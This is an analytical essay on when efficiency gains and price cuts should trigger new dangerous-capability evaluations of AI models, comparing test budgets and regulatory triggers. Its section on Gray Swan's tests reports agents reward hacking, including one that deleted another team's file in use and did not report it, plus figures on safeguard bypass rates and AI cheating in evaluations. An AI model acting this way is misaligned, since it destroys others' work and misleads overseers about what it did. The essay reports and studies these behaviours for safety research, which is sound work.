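Google tested 3.8 Flash for ordinary content safety. In automated tests, its rate of policy violations was 5.4 percentage points higher than 3.7 Flash's across languages, but changed little in English. Reviewers judged that the flagged cases were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. Google repeated these cheap tests of behaviour for a minor update, but relied on the earlier model's results for dangerous capabilities.

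Google published no new report after a price cut in the same line. Gemini 3.6 Flash cost $1.50 per million input tokens in July. In August, Google began offering it and 3.7 Flash at $0.75 until the end of the year. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to 5 November, still dates the 3.6 Flash card 21 July. A temporary discount isn't necessarily an efficiency gain, but it has the same effect on access while it lasts.

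### Open-weight models

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them afterward. OpenAI put its gpt-oss family, released in August 2025, through an unusually demanding test. It evaluated the normal version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and also fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as a well-equipped attacker might. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions didn't reach the High capability level.

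OpenAI ran this test on the 120-billion-parameter model but not the 20-billion-parameter one. Testing only the larger model is a reasonable way to measure peak capability, since the two are closely related and the larger one is stronger. But the smaller model is easier to run on a personal computer, so more people can use it without a provider monitoring them. OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to the fine-tuned larger model on most biology tests, which suggests that the release added little risk.

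Much of the public evidence on the Chinese open-weight model families comes from government testers such as AISI, which ran cyber tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. These tests are independent, but they can't prevent a release if the weights are already public.

### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

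The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
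| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide. Opus 5.5's measured cheating rate is 4.1%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The results would be least precise if each model either always or never cheated in a given scenario. Even then, the margin would be about 19 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 11 for Gemini 4 Neon, so chance can't explain the 55-point gap between them, though it could explain the 11-point gap between Neon and Hydrogen.

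The gap between the cheating rates of 3.8 Flash and Neon shows that one Gemini model's rate can be a very poor guide to another's. It doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Neon belongs to a newer generation and Google may have changed its training to reduce cheating. It also doesn't directly test Google's practice of using another model's results for 3.8 Flash, because Neon wasn't that model. A direct test would compare 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro on the same scenarios. Google's published safety comparisons for 3.8 Flash wouldn't have revealed the cheating, because they measured policy violations, tone and needless refusals, not whether the model did its work honestly.

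If a larger model is better at the relevant skills, its test results can put an upper bound on a smaller model's capabilities, but not on how often the smaller model misbehaves. The smaller model might even cheat more because it is weaker. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a study of agents that use tools, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The study suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. If so, that suppression would fail at a lower level of difficulty in a small model. Gray Swan's results can't confirm this, but they fit the laboratory evidence that compression can change a model's refusals without changing its benchmark scores.

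Cheating rates are very weak evidence about catastrophic capability, since an agent may delete a colleague's file without knowing anything useful about pathogens, or know a great deal about them and never cheat. Cheating can also distort capability tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may seem to have solved a hard task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. Evaluators would need to read transcripts before trusting the scores of a model like 3.8 Flash.

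Cheating is less directly connected to severe harm. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misaligned behaviour. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to test a model further for loss of control, but it doesn't show that the model could cause a catastrophe.

Gray Swan's test of biological safeguards bears more directly on misuse. A single attempt got past Gemini 4 Neon's protections 6.2% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone making ten would succeed at least once 47% of the time against Neon and 25% against Astra, so cheap retries matter here too. But these figures measure how often the protections fail, not how much the answers would help someone make a weapon, which only a dangerous-capability evaluation can assess.

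## Is an efficiency gain alone a good reason for new evaluations?

An efficiency gain alone is a good reason for new capability tests if attackers can now afford more computation than the earlier tests used and the extra computation would help them. This applies mainly to cyberattacks using a model that has become cheaper to run. In most other cases, evaluators can use the old results to work out what has changed, or they have to test the model anyway because it is new. Developers can also delay repeat tests by using a much larger budget the first time.

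### Why a price cut can make a result out of date

An evaluation shows only what a model did within a given budget. If testers spend $100 on each task and the model then becomes ten times cheaper to run, the old result is still correct, but it covers only a tenth of the model use an attacker can now buy with $100.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a drop in cost alone can make a real difference in risk. If a model became 100 times cheaper and changed in no other way, an attack that used to cost $100,000 would cost $1,000. In one of the company's tests, a leading model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. Irregular would treat that task as practically solved.

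Cottier (2025) writes in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough testing may cost millions of dollars a year, but that without it, people will struggle to foresee what will soon be cheap and widely available. This supports spending heavily on the first test, before prices fall, more than it supports repeating the test afterward.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers, for example by adjusting inference compute. An inference budget that matches an attacker's today may be too small a year later.

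### What unchanged weights can still reveal

Repeating a test on unchanged weights with the same token limit would find nothing new, but the result can be very different with a higher limit. In an extreme example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one model scored 0.08% on a maths benchmark with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

An eight-token limit is unrealistic, but more realistic limits can also hide abilities. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, no model reached the end with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete the attack.

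Even so, evaluators can often account for a price cut by recalculating costs, without new runs. If Irregular's model became 80% cheaper, the $224 success would cost about $45. Irregular suggests that evaluators either repeat their tests regularly or publish token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can update the costs.

The arithmetic is less informative for tasks that the model never solved. If it fails 60 independent attempts that cost $10 each, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A success might then cost as little as $200, or $20 after a tenfold price cut. More attempts would narrow the range of plausible success rates, and longer ones might solve the task.

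New runs are worthwhile only if extra computation still helps the model. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if the success rate was still rising when the test stopped. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more computation stops helping a model complete harder tasks. If the first test reached that point, a price cut lets attackers repeat what the model can already do, but a new test would probably find few new abilities. When AISI and Irregular compared models, older ones gained less from large budgets than newer ones, so retesting an old model that has become very cheap may reveal little.

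### How long a test result lasts

Testers can allow for future price cuts by giving the model more computation than attackers can currently afford. Suppose they use *M* times an attacker's present budget, and the price of running the model falls *g*-fold a year. If the attacker's budget in dollars stays the same, it will buy as much computation as the testers used after:

t = ln(M) / ln(g)

For a test at ten times the attacker's budget, with prices falling threefold a year:

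t = ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

For example, if the attacker has $1,000, the testers spend $10,000. After a year, the attacker's $1,000 buys what $3,000 bought at the time of the test. After two years, it buys what $9,000 did, and the margin runs out about five weeks later.

The result depends heavily on how fast prices fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) gives the same rough range. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

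| Yearly fall in price (*g*) | Where the rate comes from | Test at 2x the attacker's budget lasts | Test at 10x lasts | Test at 100x lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cheaper chips alone | 32 months | 105 months | 211 months |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms alone | 8 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, top of its rough range | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
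| 40-fold | Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 2 months | 7 months | 15 months |

The faster rates exaggerate the problem for any one model because they follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is often a newer model that needs its own tests. If the weights stay the same, the price can fall only through cheaper chips, better serving software or lower profit margins. A threefold yearly fall is therefore probably a cautious assumption for a single model over several years.

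Prices can also fall suddenly. OpenAI's 80% price cut for o3 let the same money buy five times as much computation. If OpenAI had tested o3 at ten times an attacker's budget, the cut would have reduced that margin to twofold. If prices then fell threefold a year, the remaining margin would be gone in about eight months. Testers therefore need to recalculate the date after a large price cut.

The margin may also be smaller than it looks, because some attackers use computation more efficiently than the testers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up. If the testers' set-up needed ten times as much computation as the attacker's for the same result, a test at ten times the attacker's budget had no margin. Irregular recommends a buffer for such differences. The *International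 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks differ in the buffer they leave between evaluation results and thresholds.

One long test run can replace several shorter ones because it also records what the model had achieved at each smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of performance against budget, which shows what attackers could do with little funding as well as with a lot. When prices fall, evaluators can look further along the same curve instead of running the test again.

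### What another evaluation costs

An automated test can cost little per attempt. AISI's cyber attempts averaged about $10 each, and all cost less than $60, even with a limit of 50 million tokens. A reliable result takes many tasks and repeated attempts, which raises the total. At that average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

Broader tests cost more. Running nine models once each on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The article puts eight repeats at about $320,000.

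| Test | Approximate cost or effort |
|---|---|
| Five attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks, at AISI's average price | $3,550 |
| Nine agent benchmarks, one model, one run each | $4,400 |
| Nine agent benchmarks, one model, eight runs each | $36,000 |
| PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Laboratory trial with human novices | 153 participants for eight weeks |

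These are small sums for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most capable models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Repeat tests of older models therefore compete for money with first tests of new ones, which are increasingly expensive.

Testing far ahead of attackers' budgets can cost more than testing every year. At ten times the computation, the 71 cyber tasks could cost up to $35,500, though less if many runs succeed early. Testing at the attacker's budget now, in one year and in two years would cost $3,550 each time, or $10,650 in total, with the same money buying more computation each time. But the large test gives earlier warning. The yearly tests reveal a dangerous ability only when attackers can already afford it, which is too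 late if the developer has published the weights.

A shortage of talent, especially people who can run operations, limits studies like the trial with 153 novices more than cost does, according to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*. GovAI's piece recommends running such studies every six months, separately from companies' release schedules. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also warns that these studies can take months to plan and run. Outside evaluators often have too little time as well, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

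Automated tests can't fully replace these trials. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet access to AI models gave the novices in the trial no significant advantage. But a price cut gives little reason to repeat that trial, since participants already had free use of the models. The tests that a price cut makes outdated are mostly automated.

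Even automated tests take up staff time, because someone has to maintain the software and check the transcripts for cheating. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paused its evaluations of new models to work on making its measurements more reliable, and Anthropic tested less often in 2024 for a similar reason. A rule that required new tests after every small efficiency gain would leave less time for improving the tests.

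### The burden on useful savings and small developers

Requiring a test after every efficiency gain would work like a tax on saving computation. Suppose a small company spends $50,000 a year on running a model and finds a way to save 20%, or $10,000 a year. A $3,550 test would cost more than a third of the first year's saving. For a company that spends $50 million a year and saves $10 million, the same test would cost less than 0.04% of that saving. The small company might reasonably decide to skip the improvement or keep it secret.

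The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated a much smaller burden. Complying with a strict draft of the EU's rules would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The Future Society used the estimate to argue for stricter rules, and the memo predates today's expensive agent tests. Its percentages are also based on the whole investment in a new model, and a company that only fine-tunes or hosts someone else's model invests far less. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* warns that a group able to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to afford the benchmarks that researchers take seriously.

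Much of this burden is avoidable because a capability result applies to a model's weights, whoever runs them. If ten companies host the same open-weight model, one good test can serve all ten. A developer that tested a model with a large budget before release can also make it cheaper to run without testing again, until users can afford more computation than the test allowed. A rule that ignored such results would discourage savings that also help defenders search their own software for flaws at lower cost.

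### Which kind of efficiency to measure

Developers and regulators would also have to agree on how to measure efficiency. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, nearly nine times fewer. But each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A rule that required a new evaluation after a fivefold efficiency gain would apply if regulators measured efficiency in tokens, but not if they measured it in dollars.

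The choice of task matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that on GPQA Diamond, the price of achieving a score in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. A developer could pick a task on which it had improved slowly to avoid a test, or one on which it had improved quickly to get good publicity. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate efficiency gains because distilled models tend to do unusually well on them.

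Estimates of efficiency progress also vary too widely for experts to settle the matter by agreeing on a single rate. Accounting rules would help with part of this problem, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven because recent laws and bills base duties on development costs and computation.

This objection is a good reason not to write a general measure of efficiency into a rule, but the outdated-budget argument requires only the number of tokens used in the last test and the lowest price at which an attacker can now run the same weights. If a model is available only through its developer, the developer could keep the price high to avoid a new test, but that would also keep costs high for attackers. For an open-weight model, competing hosts publish their prices, though an attacker with spare or stolen hardware may pay less.

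### When other models can already do the same

Once a capability is widely available, testing another model for it may have little value. If an attacker can already download a model that helps with a cyberattack, a second model with the same ability adds little marginal risk (risk beyond what existing models and tools already create). This argument is strongest when the existing model is open-weight, has no effective safeguards and costs no more to run than the new one.

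Developers also have a competitive motive to reason this way. The Frontier Model Forum notes that comparing every model with a fixed point in the past is consistent, but could hold back careful developers if others use weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account in some form. Most of these provisions concern safeguards rather than tests, but the reasoning is the same.

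A developer who makes this argument still has to do some testing, because a claim that two models are equally dangerous has to rest on tests of both. Williams and colleagues also say that a second unprotected model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold, since different models have different strengths. The risk of accidents, such as harmful health advice, tends to grow with the number of users, so a cheaper model can add risk even if its rivals are just as capable.

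The comparison also has to include price. Suppose an open-weight model can carry out an attack for $200 per success, while a rival model costs $2,000. If the rival's cost falls to $400, an attacker who can use either model still has no reason to switch. If it falls to $40, the attack costs a fifth as much as before, even though both models could already carry it out. Marginal-risk reasoning therefore supports skipping a new test in the first case but not the second.

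The reasoning fails most clearly when each developer justifies its choices by pointing to the others. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can correctly argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine, but together the five caused the illness, and some courts would hold them all liable.

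Small increases can add up in the same way. Suppose each new model is allowed to raise total risk by 5% over the level created by existing models. After 15 releases that each add the full 5%, the risk has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1), although no release exceeded the limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that this can happen when developers compare new models with the riskiest ones available. Comparing them with the technology of 2023 would show the whole increase. In practice, developers use different baselines, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise unnoticed.

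It makes sense to use marginal risk to decide which test to run first when experts have little time. But low marginal risk is a poor reason for every developer to stop testing, because someone still has to track the total risk and notice when an attack becomes cheaper.

### The verdict for each kind of efficiency gain

The argument that an efficiency gain makes an earlier test's budget outdated holds most clearly when a model's weights stay the same and it becomes cheaper to run. Even then, it holds only if price limits the attacker, extra computation still helps, and the gain has used up the margin in the earlier test's budget. A model trained with less compute needs tests whatever its benchmark scores, because it has new weights.

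| Kind of gain | Does the gain itself justify new capability tests? | What should testers do? |
|---|---|---|
| Old capability, less training compute | No, but the model is new | Run automated tests, then closer ones if it approaches a capability threshold |
| Higher capability, same training compute | No, the higher capability does | Test it as a more capable model |
| Same weights, cheaper serving | Yes, if attackers can now afford more useful computation than the last test used | Recalculate costs first, then rerun unsolved tasks with a larger budget |
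| Quantized or pruned weights | Usually not, but lower running costs use up part of the original test's margin | Check behaviour against the original and bring forward the date of the next capability test |
| Distilled weights | No, but the model may have gained abilities | Run automated tests, as for any new model |

Suppose testers gave the original model ten times an attacker's budget, and a 4-bit quantized copy costs half as much to run. An attacker can give the copy twice as many tokens for the same money, so the tenfold margin carries over to the copy as a fivefold one. If prices fall threefold a year, the margin lasts about 18 months instead of 25. This is a cautious estimate, since the copy usually does slightly worse than the original with the same number of tokens.

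For o3, whose weights didn't change, a proportionate response to the 80% price cut would have been fairly small. Evaluators could have divided the cost of each successful cyberattack by five and checked whether o3 had become the cheapest model for any of those attacks. If success rates were still rising at the old token limit, they could then have rerun the unsolved cyber tasks with five times as many tokens.

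## What else could trigger an evaluation?

A rule can trigger an evaluation without measuring efficiency. It can instead use a model's scores on cheap screening tests, a date, a change in how a developer offers the model, the developer's spending, or the lowest price at which anyone can buy a dangerous capability. Only rules that include price respond promptly when a model gets cheaper and nothing else changes. Screening is the best way to notice an efficient model from a small developer, and spending rules suit new flagship models from the largest companies. Thresholds of expected harm can help decide whether to block a model, but not whether to test it, because applying them requires test results.

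### Cheap screening that leads to full tests

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. The developer runs inexpensive benchmarks during development and before release. It can skip the full dangerous-capability evaluation as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below set marks on general tests of knowledge, maths and programming. These marks are lower than the best results of early 2024.
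- It also scores below set marks on tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- The developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the threshold scores blank but gives reference scores. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A developer might set the threshold at 50% and fully evaluate any model that reached it.

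The marks refer to a fixed date, so they don't rise when better models come out. A cheap model that matches the best of two years ago can get a full evaluation even though it isn't near the frontier. After the first full evaluation, the developer repeats the process at least every six months, and for any model with four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated.

Screening saves a lot of work even if most of its flags are false alarms. Suppose developers release 100 models a year below the legal compute threshold, and 5 of them could give dangerous help. A screen that flags all 5, along with a fifth of the other 95, sends 24 models to full evaluation. Nineteen of those are false alarms, but testers don't have to evaluate the other 76.

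METR's general thresholds would now produce far more false alarms than that. Even models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card probably exceed the scores of early 2024. A regulator could drop the general thresholds, keep the ones for hazardous skills, and require full tests only for the risk that a model was flagged for.

A screen can also miss dangerous models. *The Closing Window* (2026), which urges governments to track dangerous capabilities, concedes that benchmarks often fail to capture important abilities and are hard to translate into levels of risk. A small token budget makes missed abilities more likely, since some appear only in long runs.

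### Fixed dates and changes in deployment

Many company frameworks already schedule tests at regular intervals, which can be done without measuring efficiency. Testing every six months is enough if each test uses ten times an attacker's budget, even when prices fall 40-fold a year. If each test uses twice the attacker's budget, testing every six months is enough only when prices fall less than fourfold a year.

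Scheduled evaluations can come long after a sudden change. If OpenAI had tested o3 a week before cutting its price by 80%, the next test on a six-month schedule would have come nearly half a year after the cut. A schedule can also require tests when nothing relevant has changed.

A rule based on deployment would trigger an evaluation when a developer changes who can use a model or what they can do with it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for US law, would require large developers to publish test results when they release a model materially more capable than any they have released before. The same would apply to a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of comparable or greater capability. This second condition could cover a cheap model that is only as capable as an existing flagship but lacks its filters.

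The right test depends on what changed. Before publishing weights, a developer needs to know what an attacker could do after removing the safety training and fine-tuning the model for harm. Before letting customers fine-tune a model, the developer needs to know whether they could do the same through its service. After a price cut, recalculating costs may be enough.

A price-cut trigger should compare the current price with the price at the last full test, because small cuts add up. Three successive cuts of 50% reduce the price to an eighth of what it was. The rule should use the lowest price anyone charges for the same weights, and it could apply only to risks that are limited by price, such as cyberattacks.

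Testers may have little time before a change in deployment. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a preliminary joint assessment of K3's cyber capabilities while the weights were still private. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, after evaluators gave it initial access. Moonshot later published the weights. The assessment could warn defenders, but neither institute could require Moonshot, a Beijing company, to delay the release.

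### Tracking the lowest price of a dangerous capability

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) points out that tests of AI security agents usually measure peak attacking ability with large inference budgets. These tests show what a well-funded attacker could do, but not when ordinary criminals could afford the same attack.

A public institute could track that directly. For each of a fixed set of attack tasks, it would record the model with the lowest cost per success:

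lowest price = smallest value, across all models, of (cost per attempt ÷ success rate)

Suppose model A costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while model B costs $0.50 and succeeds 1% of the time. A success costs $200 with A and $50 with B, so the tracked price is $50, even though B is the weaker model. If A then becomes ten times cheaper, a success with A costs $20, which becomes the new tracked price. The institute could respond by testing A with a larger token budget and warning the people who defend the systems at risk.

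AISI already compares open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. Anthropic's framework would have a national AI safety institute maintain cyber evaluations and alert government and industry when models cross capability thresholds. Either programme could also report a price for each task.

The method has several weaknesses. A task that no model has solved has no price, so the tracker provides no warning before a capability appears. List prices also overstate the cost for attackers who use stolen accounts or spare hardware. Naming the cheapest model and set-up for an attack would help attackers, so the institute would have to publish only the price and share the details privately. The method also suits cyberattacks much better than biology.

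### Regulating companies by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should focus more on companies than on individual models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current year.

A covered company might have to report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or add a substantial risk of severe harm. These rules would apply whether or not a distilled or fine-tuned model counted as new, so a company couldn't avoid reporting a change by calling it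 an update. The company would have to disclose a large price cut only if it judged that the cut added substantial risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that models change too quickly for any measure of a model to work for long. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at maths and coding, but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model. They also object to triggers based on dangerous capabilities, because these give companies a reason not to look for such capabilities.

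Spending is simpler for regulators to follow. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few companies spend this much that an attempt would be easy to notice. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed record, in which companies log all their chip use, publish a breakdown about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. They designed this to verify a slowdown in AI research, but the same logs could support a rule based on a company's total compute.

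The serious weakness of spending rules is that they miss small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. If only a few companies could build such models, a separate rule could cover those companies. If many could, governments might consider restricting who may possess the models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

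Anthropic's framework has the same gap. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company with an efficient model could fall below both the compute and the financial limits. Anthropic thinks the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

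### Thresholds of expected harm

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) adds that the risk would have to be imminent.

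Testing would follow a schedule, and the harm threshold would apply afterward. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their frontier models. If they found a risk that met the threshold, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release.

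A threshold of expected harm would have the same limitation, as a rough formula shows:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

A regulator can't calculate expected harm without an evaluation, which helps to estimate the chance that an attempt to cause harm will succeed. But efficiency affects the number of attempts. If a tenfold price cut led to ten times as many attempts, expected harm would rise tenfold with no change in capability. A limit on *expected* harm could therefore account for wider access once someone had tested the model, but a limit on the damage a model *could* do, like the one in the draft, may not. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a million thefts of $1,000 count as $1 billion in damage.

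Evaluators who work permanently inside AI companies would depend less on triggers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that legislation require such evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators of this kind. They could look into a price cut or a new small model as soon as they heard of it, but only at companies that have them.

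### When capability comes from outside the model

All these rules work less well if people can make a model much more capable after its release. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why regulation was simpler when capability came mainly from larger training runs. Governments could track scarce chips and energy, and roughly predict what the next model could do.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, build on this in *Position* to argue that governance should cover more than models. They argue that testing a model before release works only if the developer can discover what people will later be able to do with it. Improving a finished model costs far less than training one, so far more people can try it, and the developer can't anticipate everything they will find. Tests before release will therefore miss more and more of what people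 can do with a model.

They describe three sources of these "non-model gains":

- More computation for each task. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Better systems around the model, such as tools, agent software or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. Once someone publishes a design like this, anyone can copy it.
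- Restricted assets, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would. Few people hold such assets, and many of the holders are governments.

They expect further gains from robots, from models that keep learning after release, and from large numbers of agents interacting.

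A price cut for a model with unchanged weights fits their argument closely, because cheaper inference makes the first kind of gain affordable. They would have developers estimate what an attacker with given resources could get from a model in a given time, instead of the model's absolute maximum, which is becoming too hard to find.

Goemans and colleagues also suggest that developers could watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media, and reassess a released model when someone finds a way to make it more capable. This would cover improvements that don't show up in price or compute figures. But most published techniques help very little, so staff would need a quick way to pick out those worth testing.

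They propose four further kinds of governance:

| What it governs | Who acts | What they would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Companies whose products make a model much more capable, such as advanced coding agents | Evaluate the whole product and add safeguards | Finding the few that matter among a very large number |
| Entities | Organisations that provide frontier models or systems | Set up internal reviews, for example before allowing much longer reasoning | Misses open-weight and decentralised development, and may favour established companies |
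| Agents | Developers and users of autonomous agents | Limit what agents can access, give them identities and test how they behave in groups | Tests of groups of agents are still immature |
| Cloud computing | Companies that rent out chips or host models | Check customers and look for signs of misuse | Privacy law, cost and coordination between providers |

Efficiency gains make misuse harder to detect through cloud monitoring because they reduce the computation it needs. A provider might notice an unusual burst of inference, for example from someone searching for software flaws, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will always need enough computation to stand out. They think a burst would be more informative if automated checks also found signs of dangerous content, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for it.

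They answer two objections. The first is that the base model still limits what extra computation or better software can achieve. They accept that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, but reply that more people can do dangerous things as cheap models improve, even if the most dangerous things still require the best models. The cyber evidence supports both sides, since extra tokens help strong models a great deal but don't always make up for using a weaker model. Their case would be stronger if they could measure how much recent progress comes from outside the base model, and they call on researchers to develop such a measure.

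The second objection is that the alternatives are impractical and pursuing them all would waste resources on a patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues agree that some may not work, but argue that waiting until model testing has clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. This is a good reason to fund research and trials now, but a weaker reason to make cloud companies monitor their customers before anyone knows whether monitoring can work.

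### Five cases compared

The table compares the triggers, assuming that:

- Screening uses fixed marks for hazardous skills and applies to every developer.
- Scheduled tests happen every six months, but only at companies that a law or framework covers.
- The deployment rule applies Anthropic's two conditions (a more capable model or weaker safeguards) to every developer, and adds tenfold price cuts.
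- The spending rule starts at $1 billion a year.

| | Tenfold price cut, same weights | Quantized copy | Distilled small model | Lagging developer matches a two-year-old frontier model with a tenth of the compute | New flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screening | No, the scores are the same | Yes, if the original was above the marks | Yes, if it scores above the marks | Probably | Yes |
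| Fixed dates | At the next date | Only at a covered company | Only at a covered company | Only if a rule covers the developer | Yes, but perhaps after release |
| Change in deployment | Yes | If its safeguards are weaker | If its safeguards are weaker or it is the developer's best model so far | Probably, since it is likely to be the developer's best model so far | Yes, because it is more capable |
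| Company spending | In the next report, or sooner if the added risk is substantial | Only at a large company | Only at a large company | Probably not | Yes |
| Harm threshold | No, it needs a test first | No | No | No | No |
| Lowest-price tracking | If it makes a tracked attack cheaper than before | If it makes a tracked attack cheaper than before | If it makes a tracked attack cheaper than before | Only if it undercuts existing models | If it makes a new attack possible |
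| Who must act? | The developer, or a public institute if the weights are open | Whoever releases the copy | Whoever trained the model | The developer, or a public institute if no rule covers it | The developer |
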